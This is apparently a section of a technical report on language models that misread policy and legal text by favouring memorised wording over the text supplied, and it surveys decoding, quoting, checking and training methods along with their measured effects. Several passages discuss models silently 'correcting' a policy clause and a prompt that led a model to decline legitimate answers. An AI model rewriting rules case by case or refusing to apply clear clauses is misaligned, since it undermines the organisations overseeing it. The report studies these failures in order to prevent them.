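People who write policies make mistakes, and they often want readers to recognize what they meant. Suppose the fourth clause of the housing policy lost its "not" and read "The checker must block a message to the housing ombudsman, whatever it contains." Enforcing those words would cut tenants off from the body that handles their complaints. In similar cases, courts may turn to the absurdity doctrine. As He, Nadeem and colleagues describe it, the doctrine lets a court disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse.

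The argument is strongest when the error is clear from the document itself. If the heading above that clause is "Messages we never block", the policy contradicts itself, and a reader can correct it without relying on what other policies usually contain. The argument is also strong when following the literal text would do serious harm and waiting to ask someone would do little harm.

It fails when a clause is merely unusual. A limit of €200 may be low, but no other part of the policy conflicts with it, and an organisation that has lost money to small frauds would have good reason to choose it. The clauses that look most like slips to a model are often the ones the organisation wrote because the usual rule didn't suit it. The model may also have learned what is usual from text written before the events that led to the change. A checker that sees only the finished policy also can't tell how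 carefully anyone proofread it, which matters here as it did for the clerk's "may".

Even where a model is justified in correcting apparent errors in a policy as it reads, limiting its verdict to "allow" or "block" can make this dangerous. With only those two answers, it cannot report a suspected misprint, so the records don't show whether it corrected a real error or misread a deliberate clause. A third answer, which names the doubtful clause and passes the case to a person, would let the organisation benefit from the model's tolerance of errors without letting it rewrite the policy case by case.

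## Ways to prevent and detect the error

The easiest safeguard for the housing association is to instruct the model to follow the policy as written. Such instructions reduced misreading in several earlier experiments but seldom eliminated it, and their effect depends on the exact wording.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared prompt instructions on 902 questions about events after the models' training. Each question came with a passage supporting a false answer. When the prompt asked for the answer the model believed, o4-mini gave the passage's answer 82.3% of the time. When the prompt told it to prefer the passage, the figure rose to 97.3%, and the other four models reached similar levels. This is a success in terms of faithfulness to the text, though Lai and Huang count it as a failure because the passages were false. The models could answer few of these questions from memory, so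 the test shows little about cases where a model strongly expects a different answer.

Asking the model to judge the passage as well as rely on it can backfire. With one prompt, models had to base their answers mainly on the passage and also judge whether it was trustworthy. On older events, which the models knew better, o4-mini then followed false passages 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9%, but its accuracy with true passages fell from 85.8% to 64.2%, mostly because it declined to answer. A policy checker with a similar prompt might refuse to apply a clear clause.

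### Amplifying the effect of the text

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the supplied text and once without it, and amplify the difference:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the text − α × logit without the text

The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The table applies the formula to the amended section on licensed firms, using invented logits and ignoring all other words.

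| | "shall" | "may" | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the section | 8 | 2 | "shall" (99.8%) |
| With the section | 5 | 4 | "shall" (73%) |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | "may" (82%) |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 | 6 | "may" (98%) |

Including the amended section in the prompt cuts the lead of "shall" over "may" from 6 points to 1, so "shall" still ranks first. With α = 1, the formula subtracts those 5 points again, which puts "may" ahead by 4. The negation training described earlier uses the same arithmetic, but its comparison prompt leaves out the "not" in the question instead of the text.

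The formula can also introduce an error where there was none. Suppose a neighbouring subsection still uses "shall", but several uses of "may" around it reduce the lead of "shall" over "may" from 6 points to 2. Ordinary decoding still copies "shall", but with α = 1 the lead becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the model writes "may".

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. For LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023, it raised the share of answers that followed the text from 9.6% to 37.7%. In another test, the model had to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". The method raised LLaMA-13B's score on this test from 23.8% to 57.1%. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, which already followed most altered passages, gained only 4 points on them and lost 3 on the unaltered ones.

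#### Newer versions of the method

*CoCoA* (2025) and an earlier method called AdaCAD replace the fixed α with a strength that varies from word to word. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that all these methods fit one formula:

adjusted probability ∝ (probability without the text)^(1 − τ) × (probability with the text)^τ

Ordinary decoding uses τ = 1, and context-aware decoding uses τ = 1 + α. Values below 1 make the model rely more on its memory.

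In their tests, context-aware decoding with α = 1 cut Llama3-8B's score on an ordinary question set from 31.6% to 14.8%. Much of the drop came from the form of the answers, because the scoring required an exact match. Llama3-8B tended to keep writing after giving the answer, while Qwen2.5-7B often stopped too soon, for example writing "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark".

Jiang and colleagues' own method sets τ above 1 when the model is more confident with the text than without it, and below 1 otherwise. When a passage contradicted what Llama3-8B had learned in training, the method raised the share of answers that came from memory from 4.5% to 33.3%. They count this as an improvement because the passages were false, but under the definition used here it is a rise in the override rate. In the worked example, the model is more confident without the section, so their formula would raise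 the probability of "shall" from 73% to about 85%.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses the prediction made without the text when the two predictions are similar and the model is confident without the text. With the published thresholds, this method would also write "shall" in the example. It amplifies the text for only 1% to 2% of words, and on 100 of the altered passages it scored 51%, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) keeps the emphasis on the text. It predicts from the model's attention whether a sentence conflicts with memory, then adjusts the strength of that emphasis to the severity of the conflict.

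*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that weighing the text against memory is better than any fixed rule that favours one of them. That is a good argument when a user wants the truth, but not when a lawyer asks which word a section contains. Despite its side effects, the 2023 method has an aim that suits the lawyer better than those of some of its successors.

All of these methods need the model's logits. Tao and Agrawal could not apply theirs to GPT-5.2 because its commercial interface doesn't provide logits. Running the model with and without the text also adds computation. Amplifying the text's influence doesn't specifically prevent a model from copying the wrong subsection, because that wording is also in the text.

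### Quoting by pointer

A model can't change the wording of a quotation if it never writes the quotation. In quoting by pointer, the model names a location and ordinary software inserts the text from that location. If asked for the amended section, the model would return only "section 12(b)", and the program would print that subsection with the word "may" unchanged.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this for structured data. To describe a basketball game, the model writes the name of a data field, such as "visitor.city", wherever it needs the value. A program then replaces the name with "Portland". On 20 games, human annotators judged over 99.5% of the references correct. The references also cut the average time people took to check the text by 20%. The main technical drawback was that in some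 tests up to 4% of outputs contained a reference the program couldn't resolve.

The guarantee covers only the inserted words. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from data on 167 famous scientists, including versions with altered facts, and then answer questions from the obituaries. Its answers matched the data 71.8% of the time when the obituaries used pointers and 69.1% when they didn't. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 78.6% with pointers and 79.3% without. Pointers made little difference to the overall score, perhaps because the obituaries left out some facts and the score combined real and altered ones.

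Most current systems give weaker guarantees. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that cite evidence, found in-line citations in 62% of studies. Readers can use the citation to find the source, but the model still writes the claim. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) prompts a model to extract passages in their original wording and forbids paraphrase, but the model can fail to comply. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares such prompting with a stricter method, in which the software permits only words that continue a passage in the cited document while the model is writing a quotation.

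A model that can output only words from the source can still quote the wrong passage or stop in the wrong place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find contract clauses and return them exactly inside a structured data format. A decoder that permitted only text from the source scored 0%, because it couldn't produce the surrounding format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model they tested, scored 56% with ordinary decoding. The other 44% includes errors in selecting and formatting the clauses, so the rate of changed words must be lower.

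CopyGen, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, proposes a stretch of source text, and the model accepts as much of it as is probable enough after a learned correction. CopyGen raised the average score of three small models on four copying tasks from 51.9% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning the models on the tasks raised the average to 91.3%. CopyGen gives a weaker guarantee than a pointer because the model can still reject an improbable word.

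A pointer can still lead to the wrong subsection, and the program will print that subsection exactly. The program also can't correct errors in its source text. If a vision-language model changed a word when transcribing the statute from a scan, the program will insert the changed word.

### Comparing every quotation with its source

When a model writes a quotation itself, a program can compare it with the source character by character. The check takes very little compute and works with any model. It would have caught most of the wrong-page quotations in the test of legal citations.

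Existing tools often allow too much difference between a quotation and its source. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. If the passage is "The agency may publish a yearly list of licensed firms" and the model writes "shall" for "may", the similarity is about 0.95. If the passage says "shall not publish" and the model drops the "not", the similarity is about 0.97. *OpenNovelty* (2026) also uses approximate matching, and ignores capitalization and the punctuation around words. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, searches the Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation. A search like this would find "publish a yearly list" in the passage even if the quotation had changed "may" to "shall" or "shall not".

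These methods are reasonable for checking whether a quotation has any source, but they can't verify a rule. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead checks whether extracted snippets appear verbatim in the full downloaded document. For legal or policy text, the program can safely ignore line breaks but should report every difference in words, numbers and punctuation.

The program should compare the quotation with the subsection the model cites, as it appears in the prompt. A public copy of the statute may predate the amendment, in which case the program would accept the old wording and reject the new. If the program searched the whole document, it would also accept a quotation from a neighbouring subsection.

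An exact quotation can still mislead if it stops too early. For example, "Block any message that contains personal data" matches the housing policy word for word but omits the exception for the person concerned. Requiring the model to quote whole clauses prevents this. String comparison cannot catch a model that quotes a clause correctly but then applies the usual rule instead, and it cannot check a paraphrased summary because there is no quotation to compare.

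### Renaming familiar terms

A program could replace "personal data" throughout the housing policy with a made-up word, such as "blicket", before passing the policy to the model. The model would then have to use the policy's own definition. Afterwards, the program would restore the original term in the output.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with exceptions, generates nonce words from the letter patterns of real words and filters out existing words and unpronounceable strings. Replacing the names throughout a document takes much more work. Tighidet and colleagues had to keep linked names consistent, such as a place and the word for its inhabitants, and spent about two hours on each document, including writing the questions.

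Unfamiliar names also make a text harder for models to use. In the same study, all nine models lost 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points of accuracy even on questions that only required finding a stated fact. The codebook experiments showed a similar drop when neutral labels replaced category names. It therefore seems better to rename only the terms that a document redefines.

None of these studies tested renaming as a safeguard in a working system. One cautious use would be to run each case twice, once with the real term and once with the nonce word, and have a person review any case where the verdicts differ. Renaming won't help when the unexpected element is "may", "not" or a number, because the program can't replace those without removing the rule.

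### Training on texts that contradict memory

A developer can also train a model to prefer the supplied text. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote passages with false facts about well-known people and places. For each question about a passage, they wrote one answer that matched the passage and one that matched the real world. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the answer that matched the passage.

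The table shows how often each model gave the real-world answer when a passage contained one false fact, which is its override rate.

| Model | Original model | With the stronger of two prompts | Fine-tuned to imitate faithful answers | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 25.6% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 44.3% | 30.3% | 42.2% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.5% | 20.0% | 40.1% | 11.0% |
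| Qwen2-7B | 43.3% | 20.3% | 42.7% | 11.6% |

Training the model to imitate faithful answers hardly helped, so it apparently had to see the memorised answer marked as the worse one. However, the training and test passages were all short texts about famous subjects with names replaced, which is a different sort of change from an amended "shall".

The obvious side effect of this training is greater trust in false documents. One training example rewards the model for accepting a passage in which a Bosnian politician is the US head of state. Bi and colleagues report no harm to general ability, but they checked this with TruthfulQA, whose questions come without documents, so the test can't show whether the trained models would repeat a false claim from a web page more often.

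*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) provides a better measure, which is the average of a model's accuracy on true documents and its accuracy on false ones. A model that always followed the document would score 100% on true documents and 0% on false ones, an average of 50%. A model that could answer 70% of the questions from memory could score at most 100% and 70%, an average of 85%. Developers who train for faithfulness should report both accuracies, so that users can see how much accuracy they would lose on tasks that call for scepticism.

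More recent evidence is limited. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) offers a new training set of passages with replaced names but leaves training on them to future work. Later training may also undo the benefit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that instruction tuning can reduce a model's reliance on the supplied text.

### Testing the actual policy before deployment

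Published override rates come from other texts and often from older models, so an organisation has to measure its own. It can do this by altering clauses of the policy it intends to use:

1. Remove a clause and record the model's verdict on each case. This shows what the model expects. Jiang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered three wordings of the question correctly, and the same precaution would help here.
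2. Write one version of the clause that requires the expected verdict and one that requires the opposite. If the model allows a payment of €350 by default, the limits could be €1,000 and €200.
3. Ask a person who hasn't seen the model's verdicts to confirm the correct answer under each version.
4. Run all the cases with the exact prompt that the working system will use, since small changes in format can shift the result greatly. The override rate is the share of cases in which the model keeps its expected verdict under the opposing clause.
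5. Repeat the test with a nonce word in place of "payment". When the only verdicts are "allow" and "hold", every error under the opposing clause looks like an override. The errors that remain with the nonce word give an idea of how many come from general difficulty.

#### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model makes no errors under the opposing clauses. If its true override rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no greater than 5%:

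0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The organisation therefore needs 299 cases without an error. If it sees one error, it needs 473 cases in total for the same conclusion. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error.

A test of 300 cases without an error rules out an error rate above 1% only for the mixture of clauses tested. If the cases cover ten clauses equally, each clause has 30, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 10% for that clause. An organisation that needs the 1% assurance for its payment limit has to write 299 cases about that limit. Running one case 300 times is no substitute, because a model often repeats the same misreading.

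The test also has to be repeated whenever the model, the prompt or the policy changes. Lai and Huang recommend keeping a fixed set of questions to measure change over time, adding new questions, and reporting results for the two sets separately. When testing a policy, new cases would also guard against prompts tuned to the old ones.

### Which method suits which misreading

The table includes results from earlier sections for instructions, definitions and fine-tuning.

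| Method | Misreading it addresses | Evidence | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to follow the text exactly | Corrected words and names | Halved silent corrections in two models' summaries; cut one model's transcription errors by a quarter on pages with shuffled words | Corrections made despite the instruction |
| Supplying the definition | Ordinary meaning of a redefined word | GPT-6-astra followed 99.8% of new meanings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0% | Weaker models that ignore the definition |
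| Context-aware decoding | Memorised word or answer | Text-following answers rose from 9.6% to 37.7% in LLaMA-30B (Shi and colleagues) | Text from the wrong passage |
| Quoting by pointer | Changed wording in a quotation | Over 99.5% of references correct (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | Wrong location, faulty transcription, wrong conclusion |
| Exact string comparison | Changed or invented quotations | Would have exposed 92% of the wrong-page quotations GPT-5 accepted | Omitted exceptions, paraphrases, wrong conclusions |
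| Renaming | Ordinary meaning of a redefined term | Not tested as a safeguard | Changed numbers, "not", "shall" and "may" |
| Fine-tuning on legal copying | Text from the wrong subsection | GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 56% to 100% on amended law | Possibly restored wording, which this model never produced |
| Training on contradicting texts | Memorised answer | Override rate fell from 43.3% to 11.6% in Qwen2-7B (Bi and colleagues) | False documents, which the model may trust more |
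| Negation training | Answer unchanged by "not" | Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 85.0% of cases, up from 46.9% | Prohibitions in long documents, not tested |
| Altered-policy check | Any misreading that changes a verdict | 299 cases without an error rule out a rate of 1% | Clauses that the test doesn't cover |
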